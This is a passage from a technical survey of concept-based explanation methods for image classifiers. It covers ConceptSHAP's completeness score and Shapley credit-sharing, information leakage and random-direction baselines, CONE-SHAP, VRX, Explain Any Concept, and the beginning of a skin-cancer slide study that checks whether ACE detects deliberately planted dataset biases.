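Yeh and colleagues use XOR (exclusive or) to illustrate why sets of concepts need their own score. The XOR of several yes/no features is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Their example is a model that computes the XOR of $m$ features, each present in half of the inputs independently of the others.

Let $m$ be 3, and suppose that the first feature is present and the second is absent. If the third is absent, the count is one and the answer is "yes". If the third is present, the count is two and the answer is "no". Somebody who knows only the first two features can do no better than guess, so the completeness of those two features is (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0. Adding the third raises it to 1. For any $m$, every set that lacks even one feature scores zero.

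TCAV would probably miss these concepts, because adding a feature changes the answer to "yes" in half of the cases and to "no" in the other half, much as a random direction would.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2020, called the example pathological because a subset of concepts usually carries partial information. The reviewer also worried that such concepts would be hard to find. If completeness stays at zero until every concept has been found, an algorithm that improves the concepts gradually gets little information about which changes help.

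### Learning concepts instead of clustering segments

ACE's k-means step groups similar segments whether or not they help the network classify anything. Yeh and colleagues instead treat the concept vectors as adjustable numbers and optimize them together with $g$:

$$\max_{c,\,g}\;\log P\big[h_y(g(v_c(x)))\big]+R(c)$$

The first part is the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class after the reduction to concept scores. It stands in for completeness, because accuracy changes in jumps and gradient methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. On its own, it could produce directions that are useful for classification but meaningless to people. The second part, $R(c)$, therefore contains two regularizing terms, which steer the search towards concepts that people can interpret:

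$$R(c)=\lambda_1\frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{x_t\in T_k}\phi(x_t)\cdot c_k}{mK}-\lambda_2\frac{\sum_{j\neq k}c_j\cdot c_k}{m(m-1)}$$

$T_k$ is the set of the $K$ training patches nearest to concept $k$. The first term is the average similarity between each concept and these patches. Increasing it moves the concept vector towards a group of similar patches, so the vector acts much like a cluster centre. Those patches later serve as the concept's examples. The second term, which is subtracted, is the average similarity between different concepts. The optimization therefore pushes concepts apart, which should reduce duplicates.

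The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two terms. Yeh and colleagues recommend making them as large as possible while completeness stays high, usually above 0.95. They used 0.1 for simple drawings of shapes and 10 for photographs of animals, where the optimization was harder. They set $K$ to half the average number of images per class.

Unlike ACE, this method runs once for all classes, so several classes can share a concept.

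### Dividing the credit

ConceptSHAP splits the completeness score among the concepts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players has earned together. The rule considers every order in which the players could have joined the group, and gives each player the average of what they added on joining. For a concept $c_i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, this is

$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}}\frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{c_i\})-\eta(S)\big]$$

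The term in square brackets is the gain in completeness from adding $c_i$ to the concepts in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the concepts in which exactly those in $S$ come before $c_i$.

Suppose that concept A alone has a completeness of 0.5, concept B alone has 0.4, and the two together have 0.6.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
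| B, then A | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average (ConceptSHAP) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two concepts carry much of the same information, so each adds less when it comes second. In the XOR example, only the last concept to join adds anything. Each of the $m$ concepts comes last in $1/m$ of the orders, so each receives $1/m$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the completeness of the whole set, as 0.35 and 0.25 add up to 0.6.
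- **Symmetry.** Two concepts that make the same difference to every subset receive the same value.
- **Dummy.** A concept that never changes the completeness of any subset receives zero.
- **Additivity.** If one completeness measure is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two.

These axioms justify the way of dividing the score. They provide no evidence that completeness is the right quantity to divide.

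Additivity makes a per-class version possible. Yeh and colleagues calculate the accuracy in the numerator from the images of class $j$ alone and keep the same $g$ and the same denominator. The Shapley values of this class score show which concepts help most in recognising, say, rabbits. Averaging a concept's values over all classes, weighted by class size, gives its overall ConceptSHAP again. (*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) applies Shapley values to the segments of a single image instead.)

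### How duplicates split the credit

Now add an exact copy of A to the example. The copy contributes nothing once A is present, and A contributes nothing once the copy is present. Averaging over all orders gives these values:

| Concepts in the set | Each copy of A | All copies of A together | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A twice, B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A three times, B | 0.142 | 0.425 | 0.175 |

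With three copies of A, B ranks first, although A is more informative on its own. Duplicates such as the three ocean concepts all keep their high scores under TCAV, but under ConceptSHAP they would share credit and might drop below weaker concepts. A reader of either list needs to look for duplicates. In the ConceptSHAP list, adding up the values of similar-looking concepts gives a better idea of what their shared pattern contributes, because the total for A changes much less than the value of each copy.

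### The synthetic-shapes study

To test whether the method finds the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues made a dataset in which they knew which concepts mattered. Each of 15 shapes, such as a cross, has a 50% chance of appearing in an image, in a random colour and place. Each image also has 15 yes/no labels that depend only on the first five shapes. For example, one label is "yes" if the second, third or fourth shape is present, and another is "yes" if exactly one of the second and third is present. A five-layer CNN trained on 48,000 images predicted the labels with 99.9% accuracy, so it must have used all five relevant shapes.

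Each discovery method then returned five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten nearest examples of each concept and chose the most common and coherent of the 15 shapes. Each student saw the results of two methods, so eight people judged each method. The methods included k-means, ACE and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ACE ran in two versions, one with its usual superpixels and one with the same patches as the other methods.

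| Method | Correct shapes out of 5 | Answers matching the majority, out of 5 | Automated alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE on superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 | not calculated |
| ACE on patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| New method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The last column measures how accurately the best-matching concept vectors detect the five relevant shapes without human judges. Guessing would give about 0.5.

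The students mostly agreed about what ACE's concepts showed, although up to half of those concepts were wrong or repeated. Concepts can therefore pass a coherence test like the one in the ACE paper and still miss much of what the network uses. Among the other methods, Yeh and colleagues found that ACE returned the same shape more than once, one PCA concept mixed two shapes, and one k-means concept showed a shape that had no effect on the labels.

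The design of the study favoured the new method. K-means and PCA use only the activations, while the new method optimizes its concepts to predict the labels. Yeh and colleagues also asked for exactly five concepts, the correct number, which an analyst would not normally know. The result does ease the reviewer's worry about XOR, since five of the 15 labels involved it and the method still found every shape. But these labels combined only two or three shapes, and other labels gave more direct clues, such as one that was simply the presence of the third shape.

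### Animals with Attributes

The second image experiment used Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of 50 animal classes, which an Inception-V3 network classified with 90% accuracy. Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts from 26,905 training images. They then deleted one of any two concept vectors whose dot product was above 0.95, which left 53. Almost a quarter of the concepts were near-copies, even though the objective contains a term that pushes concepts apart. Two similar concepts just below the cut-off would both remain and split the credit between them.

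One of the 53 concepts showed grass and had a high per-class value for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another, an oval head with large, round black eyes, was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Several more showed backgrounds, including sky or ocean, sand, and a grey surface like an asphalt road. This method, like ACE, therefore finds background concepts. If a background helps to predict the animal, optimizing for completeness will tend to include it.

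The new method had the highest completeness on both image datasets. This is unsurprising, because it is the only method compared that optimizes for completeness. Its score fell considerably without the completeness term in its objective.

The published version includes a small test with people on real photographs, which a NeurIPS reviewer had asked for. Yeh and colleagues showed ten people four images of a concept and asked which of three further images belonged with them. People chose correctly 73.3% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means and 26.7% for PCA; guessing would give 33.3%. Each method was tested on three concepts, so each figure comes from 30 answers. The new method clearly beat PCA, but its lead over k-means, 22 correct answers to 18, could easily be chance.

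### What a flexible mapping can recover

The completeness score counts everything that $g$ recovers from the concept scores. A person may see only "grass" in a concept's examples, but small differences in the concept's score can carry other information. If patches from rabbit photographs tend to score 0.31 and patches from weasel photographs 0.34, $g$ can learn to tell the animals apart by a difference that has nothing to do with how much grass a person sees.

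Researchers who study concept bottleneck models call this problem leakage. These models predict a set of concepts, then classify the image from those predictions alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where a concept's score contains more information about the class than the concept's true presence or absence does. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with datasets whose concepts, by design, reveal nothing about the class. A model that used continuous concept scores still reached high accuracy. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected.

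Yeh and colleagues' threshold removes some of this extra information by setting all values below $\beta$ to zero. Values above $\beta$ remain continuous, though, and for the animal photographs $\beta$ was 0, so the threshold removed only negative values. The score also includes the position of each patch, which gives $g$ more information.

### Random directions

If $g$ can recover so much, even meaningless directions might score well. For example, suppose each image's activations are just two numbers, and one image has activations (3, 1). Measuring them along two meaningless directions, (2, 1) and (1, −1), gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 3 − 1 = 2. Solving these two equations recovers (3, 1) exactly, and the rest of the network can then classify the image as before.

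*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves a general version for linear classifiers. With random directions as concepts, the expected error falls linearly with the number of directions and reaches zero when there are as many directions as activations. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that far fewer may be enough, because a network's activations tend to occupy only a small part of the available space. If that part is a flat 20-dimensional subspace, 20 random directions are normally enough to reconstruct every activation in it, even if the layer outputs thousands of numbers. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, random directions gave about the same accuracy as the same number of meaningful concepts.

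Those experiments used bottleneck models, whose final classifier learns from the concept scores. The completeness score keeps the original classifier, but $g$ does the reconstruction that the argument depends on. The main difference is that Yeh and colleagues discard some information through thresholding and rescaling, so the exact mathematical result does not carry over. The choice of directions also matters, since in their comparison the version without the completeness objective scored much lower with the same number of concepts. A high score still means little without a baseline, such as the completeness of an equal number of random directions, which would show how much of the score is due to the concepts.

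Another of Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests shows how training a classifier on concepts can hide that the concepts are poor. They trained concept detectors on abstract patterns and applied them to pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square. A classifier trained on the detectors' outputs was right every time. A fixed rule that assumed each detector responded to the concept it was labeled with, such as "red" or "striped", was right only 21% of the time. The outputs contained enough information to identify the objects, but the labels didn't describe that information reliably.

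### True labels or the network's answers

Yeh and colleagues describe completeness as how well the model's prediction can be recovered from the concepts, but their formula compares the recovered prediction with the true label. These two measures can differ whenever the network makes mistakes.

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. One set of concepts reproduces the network's answer on all 100, including the ten errors. A second set leads to the right answer on the ten images the network got wrong, but a wrong answer on ten it got right. Both sets reach 90% accuracy and have a completeness of 1, but the second agrees with the network on at most 80 images. A set could even score above 1 if $g$ corrected some of the network's errors without adding new ones.

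*Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) calculates the score from true labels but describes it as a measure of consistency with the original network.

Scoring against true labels gives no credit for explaining a network's errors, which are the most interesting cases for somebody trying to find out why it fails. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, therefore replace the labels with the network's own outputs. In their example of a model that decides on loans, whether applicants later repay is irrelevant to how much their profession influenced the decision.

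### Sufficient or necessary

Feng and colleagues also worked out what completeness measures in the simplest case, with one yes/no concept and a classifier that has two possible answers. They code the classifier's answer $h(x)$ and the concept $c(x)$ as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The best accuracy that any $g$ can reach is then

$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\,\big|\cdot P(c(x)=\ell)$$

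where $\mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]$ is the average answer among images with that value of the concept. Suppose 40 of 100 images show stripes and the classifier says "zebra" for 36 of them. Of the other 60, it says "zebra" for 6. The average answers are 0.8 with stripes and −0.8 without, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.9. Counting confirms this, because guessing "zebra" exactly when there are stripes matches the classifier on 36 + 54 = 90 images.

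The calculation is much faster in this case because $g$ does not have to be trained. But it requires images with concept labels, and concept discovery is meant for situations without such labels. The theorem also does not cover sets of several concepts with continuous scores, where most of the difficulties with $g$ arise.

Completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient, meaning that knowing about it is enough to predict the answer. Under strong assumptions about the network's last layer, Feng and colleagues show that a continuous version of TCAV measures something closer to necessity, or how consistently the concept is present when the network gives that answer. For example, being a cheetah is sufficient for being a member of the cat family but not necessary, since there are other cats. TCAV and ConceptSHAP may therefore rank the same concepts differently without either being wrong.

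Sufficiency here measures how well concepts predict the network's answer, and a concept can predict an answer without causing it. If most rabbits in the photographs sit on grass and few other animals do, grass will help predict the answer "rabbit" even if the network responds only to the ears. A high value for the grass concept is a reason to suspect that the network uses grass, but confirming this would require changing the grass and seeing whether the answer changes.

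Yeh and colleagues did run such a test on text. They trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and their method found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. One consisted of phrases with words like "worst" and "awful", and another of milder criticism with words like "not" and "too". Adding five phrases of the first kind to each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding five of the milder kind lowered it only to 0.364. Adding random sentences hardly changed it. Both concepts clearly influence the network, but the milder one had the higher ConceptSHAP, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the other concept does not cover. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept adds to the explanation, which may differ from how strongly it changes the output.

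*CEBaB* (2022) provides a harder test, using restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect at a time, such as the food or the noise. A set of four labelled aspects had a completeness score above 0.9 for every network tested, but an adapted version of ConceptSHAP was little if any better than random at predicting the direction in which a rewrite would move the network's output. The comparison was somewhat unfair to ConceptSHAP, which had no information about whether the rewrite made an aspect better or worse. TCAV also lacked this information and did no better. These are text models, but the result suggests that a high completeness score does not show what each concept does.

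### The cost of subsets

Computing exact Shapley values requires the completeness of every subset of concepts. The 53 animal concepts have $2^{53}$ subsets, about nine quadrillion, and in principle each needs its own best $g$. Yeh and colleagues therefore use KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression. Finding and scoring the animal concepts took about three hours on one graphics card. The estimates may not satisfy the axioms exactly. In the film-review experiment, the four values add up to 0.90, but the efficiency axiom requires them to add up to the completeness, which is 0.97.

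The scores also depend on the user's choices. Another NeurIPS reviewer listed the design of $g$, the number of concepts, the threshold and the layer, and objected to the advice to move back from the output until reaching a layer the user is "happy with". The authors' reply satisfied the reviewer, but completeness scores from two studies are comparable only if both used a similar $g$. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) avoids training $g$ by calculating completeness from the network's own weights. The concepts' contributions plus a remainder then equal the class score, apart from a constant.

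## Explaining a single prediction: CONE-SHAP, VRX and Explain Any Concept

ACE and ConceptSHAP score a concept for a class or a whole dataset. If ACE gives jerseys a high score for "basketball", that score is the same for every basketball picture, including those without a jersey. Explaining why the network classified one photograph as "basketball" requires scores for that photograph.

Three methods use segments to explain a single prediction. CONE-SHAP and the Visual Reasoning eXplanation framework (VRX), both from 2021, cluster segments from many pictures of a class, then look for members of those clusters in the picture being explained. Explain Any Concept (EAC), from 2023, drops the clustering and uses only regions of that picture.

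### Scoring a segment by removing it

CONE-SHAP, the method proposed in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, finds concepts much as ACE does, with the same three SLIC cuts and k-means, but with 20 clusters per class. The main difference is in the scoring. Instead of measuring gradients along a CAV, CONE-SHAP blanks out segments and records how far the class score falls. If $g(x)$ is the class score for image $x$, and $x\setminus S$ is the image without the segments in $S$, the value of $S$ is

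$$v(S)=g(x)-g(x\setminus S)$$

The simplest way to use this is occlusion, which removes one segment at a time. But if a jeep has two visible wheels, removing either one may hardly change the score while the other remains, as with ACE's duplicate ocean concepts. Occlusion would then make the wheels look unimportant. The Shapley value, which ConceptSHAP applies to concepts, also counts the effect of removing a segment when others are already missing. The table gives invented figures for the left wheel, with the right wheel and a door as the only other segments.

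| Already removed | Further drop when the left wheel goes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1/3 |
| Right wheel | 5 | 1/6 |
| Door | 2 | 1/6 |
| Right wheel and door | 3 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value is 1/3 + 5/6 + 2/6 + 3/3 = 2.5, while occlusion gives only 1.

### Neighbours instead of all coalitions

The example has four coalitions (sets of other segments that may be missing), and each requires running the network twice, with and without the left wheel. Each additional segment doubles the number of coalitions. With ACE's coarsest cut of 15 segments, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 coalitions and 32,768 masked images to classify. With 80 segments, there are about 10²⁴ masked images.

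CONE-SHAP reduces this number by assuming that a segment interacts mainly with its neighbours. Physical neighbours touch it in the picture, and semantic neighbours belong to the same cluster, as the two wheels do. All other segments stay visible throughout. Because even a neighbourhood can be large, the method draws $k$ segments from it at random, calculates the Shapley value within this small group, and averages over $M$ draws:

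$$\hat\phi(i)=\frac{1}{Mk}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N_t,\ i\in S}\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{\binom{k-1}{|S|-1}}$$

Here $N_t$ is the group in draw $t$, which includes segment $i$. The binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of the same size, so each size has equal weight. The researchers used $k=5$ and $M=1$, which gives 2⁴ = 16 coalitions and 32 masked images per segment. All 145 segments of a picture then need at most 4,640 runs of the network.

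In a test on five classes, extra draws made little difference. Larger groups helped more. As $k$ rose from 1 to 5, the network's accuracy on pictures containing only the most important concepts rose from 31.6% to 42.8%. Accuracy was still rising between $k=4$ (40.8%) and $k=5$, so five may be too few for the best estimate. The neighbourhood assumption can also fail. For example, a dog's ears and tail neither touch nor belong to the same cluster, yet the network may need at least one of them to recognise the dog.

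Arranging the pieces in a hierarchy also saves computation. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that divides the total among groups, then divides each group's share among its members. If 64 pieces form four groups, each with four subgroups of four pieces, the number of combinations falls from 2⁶⁴ to about 2⁴⁺⁴⁺⁴ = 4,096. The result depends on the groups, though, and Zhou and colleagues argue that SLIC often produces poor ones.

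### From segment values to a class score

CONE-SHAP obtains a class-level score for a concept $C$ by averaging the values of all segments in its cluster:

$$\text{score}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi(i)$$

Suppose the wheel cluster has four segments, two from one jeep picture with values of 2.5 and 1.5, and two from another with values of 0.5 and −0.5. The class score for wheels is the average of the four values, which is 1. To explain a single picture, the method adds the values of that picture's segments, which gives 4 for the first jeep and 0 for the second. In one of the paper's own examples, the windscreen is the most important concept in one jeep picture, while the jeep's body ranks first in another where no windscreen is visible.

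Unlike the TCAV score, this average reflects the size of each effect. But it doesn't reflect how often a concept occurs, so a concept with large values in six pictures can outrank one with moderate values in all fifty. The average also favours concepts that SLIC captures in large segments, because removing a large segment usually does more damage than removing a small one.

The main experiment used Inception-V3 and 20 random ImageNet classes. It measured the network's accuracy after adding each method's top concepts to a blank picture or removing them from the full one.

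| Method | Accuracy with the top concept only (%) | Accuracy with the top five (%) | Accuracy without the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 11.6 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| Occlusion | 44.4 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Shapley values from random sampling | 44.6 | 63.4 | 5.9 |
| CONE-SHAP | 46.6 | 67.8 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement over ACE comes from scoring concepts by removing them, since plain occlusion already achieves much of it. The test also measures the effect of removing and adding segments, so it favours methods that score them this way. The neighbourhoods bring a smaller gain, and neither kind seems essential, since accuracy with the top five concepts was still 66.0% without physical neighbours and 66.4% without semantic ones.

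The same experiments show a weakness of TCAV scores. The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly each method's scores were spread over its top five concepts. Entropy reaches its maximum of 1.61 when all five scores are equal. ACE's value was 1.59 and CONE-SHAP's was 1.26. ACE's top five scores were therefore almost equal, so their order may mean little.

A later test was much less favourable to CONE-SHAP. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, trained a separate classifier to recognise images from their concepts alone. With CONE-SHAP's concepts, it was right 10.0% of the time on handwritten digits and 10.4% on a set of ten everyday classes, which is no better than guessing. With concepts from CRAFT, which factorises activations instead of clustering superpixels, it was right 99.4% and 88.6% of the time. Boubekki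 and colleagues suspect that cut-out segments are too unlike the network's training pictures to produce useful activations. The test evaluates the discovery step, which CONE-SHAP shares with ACE, and not the Shapley calculation. Scoring at chance level on simple digits could also be due to how they adapted the method to this task.

### Gradients and graphs in VRX

A plain cluster doesn't record where its segments were in the original images. ACE enlarges every segment to fill the frame, so the same wheel would give the same activations whether it appeared at the bottom of a fire engine or in the sky above it. In *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) designed VRX so that its explanations include how concepts are arranged in the image.

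VRX first changes how ACE chooses its segments. When ACE was given 50 pictures of ambulances, most of the top concepts it returned were background. VRX therefore starts with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses the gradients of the class score at the last convolutional layer to estimate which areas support the class. VRX then blanks out every pixel whose heatmap value is below a threshold and cuts only the remaining area into segments.

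This limits the search to whatever the gradients highlight, which Ge and colleagues describe as the foreground. Background that strongly influences the network could remain, but weaker influences disappear before anyone can examine them. This is a drawback for a developer checking whether the network relies on surroundings when it shouldn't. ACE, by contrast, listed the asphalt under police vans and gave it a low score.

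To explain a new picture, VRX compares the picture's segments with the average activations of each class's top concepts and treats close matches as detected concepts. It then builds a graph for each candidate class. For example, a picture of a fire engine might get a fire-engine graph and an ambulance graph. The nodes are concepts, and a placeholder stands in for any that are missing. Every pair of nodes has an edge in each direction, which makes 12 edges for four concepts.

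Each edge starts with the coordinates of the two concepts it connects. If a ladder is at (0.5, 0.2) and a wheel at (0.3, 0.8), the edge from the ladder to the wheel starts as (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8). Moving the wheel leaves its node unchanged but alters the six edges that touch it. A graph network then updates each node with information from the others:

$$f_i^{\text{new}}=W_1f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}W_3\,\big[e_{ji}W_2f_j,\ p_{ji}\big]$$

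Here $f_i$ is the list of numbers for concept $i$, $p_{ji}$ is the position information on the edge from $j$ to $i$, and the square brackets join two lists into one. The matrices $W$ and $e_{ji}$ are learned, where $e_{ji}$ controls how much concept $j$ influences concept $i$ and has a separate value for each class. After three of these updates, a final layer combines the graphs into one score per class.

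Ge and colleagues trained the graph network on 400 images per class, sometimes with one concept hidden, to reproduce the original classifier's output. VRX calculates how much a node or edge contributes to a class by multiplying the final values of that node or edge by the gradient of the class score with respect to them. For example, a negative contribution to "fire engine" helps explain why the classifier did not recognise the picture as a fire engine.

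### Testing the diagnosis by editing pictures

Ge and colleagues tested these explanations on 119 pictures that Xception, another CNN trained on ImageNet, had misclassified. In one, Xception mistook a fire engine for an ambulance, and VRX gave the wheel area a negative contribution to "fire engine". When they replaced that area with wheels from another fire engine, Xception classified the picture correctly. After similar edits to all 119 pictures, only 5 were still misclassified. When they pasted in random patches instead, 117 were still misclassified, and when they replaced concepts that VRX had rated as good with equally good ones, 115 were still misclassified.

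This is strong evidence that the areas VRX identified as causing errors matter to Xception, but weaker evidence for the graph. VRX attributed only 6 of the 119 errors to structure alone and 108 to a mixture of concepts and structure, and the edits changed the appearance of parts. The controls also don't include finding bad segments with a simpler method, such as occlusion, and replacing them in the same way.

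Ge and colleagues examined structure more directly in two further experiments. When they moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, the contributions of the edges connected to the wheels fell, as they should, although they show only two examples of this kind. They also trained a network on toy vehicles with a deliberate bias, in which every bus had one pose, every military vehicle a second and every tank a third. On a test set with all three poses for each class, the network was right 50% of the time. In VRX's explanations, the parts of a misclassified vehicle typically supported the correct class, while their arrangement counted against it. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, whereas adding 450 in the original pose did not improve it.

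A more basic difficulty with explanation by imitation is that two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Ge and colleagues give the graph network the coordinates of every concept, so it can learn to rely on them even if the original classifier makes little use of layout. This matters because some networks recognise many pictures whose parts are out of place, as the stitching and shuffling experiments showed. An edge with a large contribution therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the classifier relies on layout, and moving the part in the picture is a way to check.

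### Explain Any Concept

*Explain Any Concept* (EAC; Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) replaced superpixels with SAM masks. In a photograph of a train, the masks might cover the train, the track and the sky. EAC calculates a Shapley value for each mask, using the network's probability for its original answer when only some masks are visible. The explanation is the picture with the highest-scoring masks visible and the rest hidden.

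EAC doesn't cluster the regions or compare them with other images. Its "concepts" are therefore regions of a single image, whereas in ACE a concept is a pattern shared by many images.

The number of coalitions is again the obstacle. Sun and colleagues estimate the Shapley values from 50,000 random coalitions, and running the full network on all of them took more than 24 hours for one picture. They therefore train a small stand-in, which they call a per-input equivalent:

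$$f'(b)=f_{\text{fc}}(h(b))$$

The input $b$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each mask. If the masks are train, track and sky, (1, 0, 1) means the track is hidden. A small network $h$ turns this list into numbers like those that normally enter the original network's last layer, $f_{\text{fc}}$, which EAC reuses unchanged. To train $h$, EAC hides various combinations of masks, runs the real network on the resulting pictures, and adjusts $h$ until the stand-in gives similar outputs. The stand-in never processes pixels, so it can evaluate thousands of coalitions quickly. It is valid only for that picture, so EAC has to train a new one for each picture it explains.

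This reduced the time to about four minutes per picture. Reusing the last layer raised the insertion score on ImageNet (the average class probability as regions appear in order of importance) from 50.4 to 81.8. An ordinary linear stand-in scored 78.1 in 36 seconds, so it provides most of the benefit in much less time.

In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues explained the predictions of a ResNet-50 on two photo datasets, ImageNet and COCO. They gave the other methods SLIC superpixels. The strongest of these methods were LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs with different superpixels hidden, and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a reference image back through the network. A lower deletion score is better.

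| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 83.4 | 83.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 79.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 78.2 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 64.5 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 20.1 |

EAC leads clearly on insertion and narrowly on deletion. Its regions and scoring both differ from those of the other methods, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the lead.

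For each of 200 pictures, three of six graduate students also chose the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two agreed on 184 pictures, and they preferred EAC for 137 of these, followed by DeepLIFT with 13. A neat outline of a train is easier to understand than scattered superpixels, even if the network relied on something else.

### Large masks, black filler and overlaps

The insertion score can reward masks simply for being large, which matters when explanations use SAM masks. In *LCE*, Kong, Gong and Wang (2024) applied EAC to breast ultrasound scans and found that it had the best insertion score of eight methods, 0.87, because its explanations often showed almost the entire scan. When they multiplied the scores by the share of the image left hidden, EAC fell to last place with 0.18, while their own method, which uses a version of SAM trained on medical images, came first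 with 0.56. These figures imply that EAC's explanations covered nearly three quarters of the image on average, compared with about an eighth for the new method. The weighting is open to dispute, since it penalises any large explanation even when the network does use most of the image.

Kong and colleagues found another problem with how these methods hide a region. Their classifier gave a completely black image a 96% probability of being a benign tumour, so blacking out part of a scan added evidence for "benign" as well as removing information. They instead filled hidden regions with random noise that had the same average and spread as the scans. They also ran the real network on every coalition rather than using the stand-in, which was practical because the number of masks was small and preset.

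Another difficulty is that SAM masks can overlap. If a car and its wheel are separate masks, a coalition that hides the car but shows the wheel requires the wheel's pixels to be both hidden and shown. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) point out that EAC also calculates its values only once, on the masks SAM provides, so it can't recover a small detail that SAM missed. Their alternative builds a tree of regions by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour step by step until the whole image is one region. It then works back down the tree, repeatedly splitting the region with the largest value. Each split needs only two more runs of the network, so no stand-in is needed.

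Twenty students ranked four kinds of explanation, and they put this one first in 51% of cases and Grad-CAM first in 33%. Rashid and colleagues did not include EAC in any of their comparisons, so their criticism of it is based on its design, not on measured results.

The choice of regions can determine whether a user notices a fault. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of segmenting scanned documents for LIME. Segments that followed the layout revealed that a classifier was relying on identification codes printed on the pages, a shortcut that superpixels often obscured. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) also replaces LIME's superpixels, using SAM masks arranged in a hierarchy of objects and parts.

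### Regions without a cluster

Because EAC doesn't cluster segments, it needs only one picture and can work for rare objects that nobody has 50 examples of. It also can't put a segment in the wrong cluster or split the ocean into three concepts. The user sees the region in the picture itself, instead of typical segments from other photographs.

But the network's activation space then isn't used to find the candidates. SAM would outline the same train for any classifier, including an untrained one. Boubekki and colleagues object to outside segmentation tools for this reason. A texture that runs across several objects might strongly affect the network's prediction but never appear as a candidate.

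EAC's larger limitation, which it shares with heatmaps, is that it doesn't show what the network relies on for a whole class. If EAC highlights the floor in one basketball picture, finding out whether the network relies on floors in general requires many more pictures and a way to decide which of their regions show the same thing.

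## Skin cancer slides: can ACE find planted biases?

Researchers can use a class-level method such as ACE to check whether a classifier relies on the wrong things. This use is hard to test on ImageNet photographs, because nobody knows for certain what the network relies on. When jerseys outranked the basketball, for example, the cause could have been the network or the way SLIC cut up the pictures. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues therefore planted flaws in the training data of networks that recognise skin cancer, then checked whether ACE revealed them (*Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, 2022). To pass, ACE also had to show nothing unusual for networks trained without the flaws.

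The images show thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories slice, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and earlier research had found that networks can learn these differences. A network that relies on them instead of signs of disease may do well in tests but fail at another hospital.

### Two collections of slides and a heatmap

The slides came from two public collections. One, from Queensland, Australia, has 290 slides of three non-melanoma skin cancers: 140 of basal cell carcinoma, 60 of squamous cell carcinoma and 90 of intra-epidermal carcinoma, an early form. These slides come with maps that mark the type of tissue in each area. The other collection, from the Cancer Genome Atlas, has 470 melanoma slides from several countries and no tissue maps.

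A whole slide is too large for a network, so Sauter and colleagues cut out tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. They counted a Queensland tile as cancerous if any of its pixels lay in a cancerous area. For each experiment, they trained a small CNN from scratch to sort tiles into two classes, such as cancerous and non-cancerous.

They ran ACE with its usual three SLIC segmentations and 40 segments per cluster, and repeated the TCAV step 100 times. But they did not enlarge the segments, because cell size is medically informative. Each segment therefore stayed small, and grey filler covered the rest of the tile, which later caused problems.

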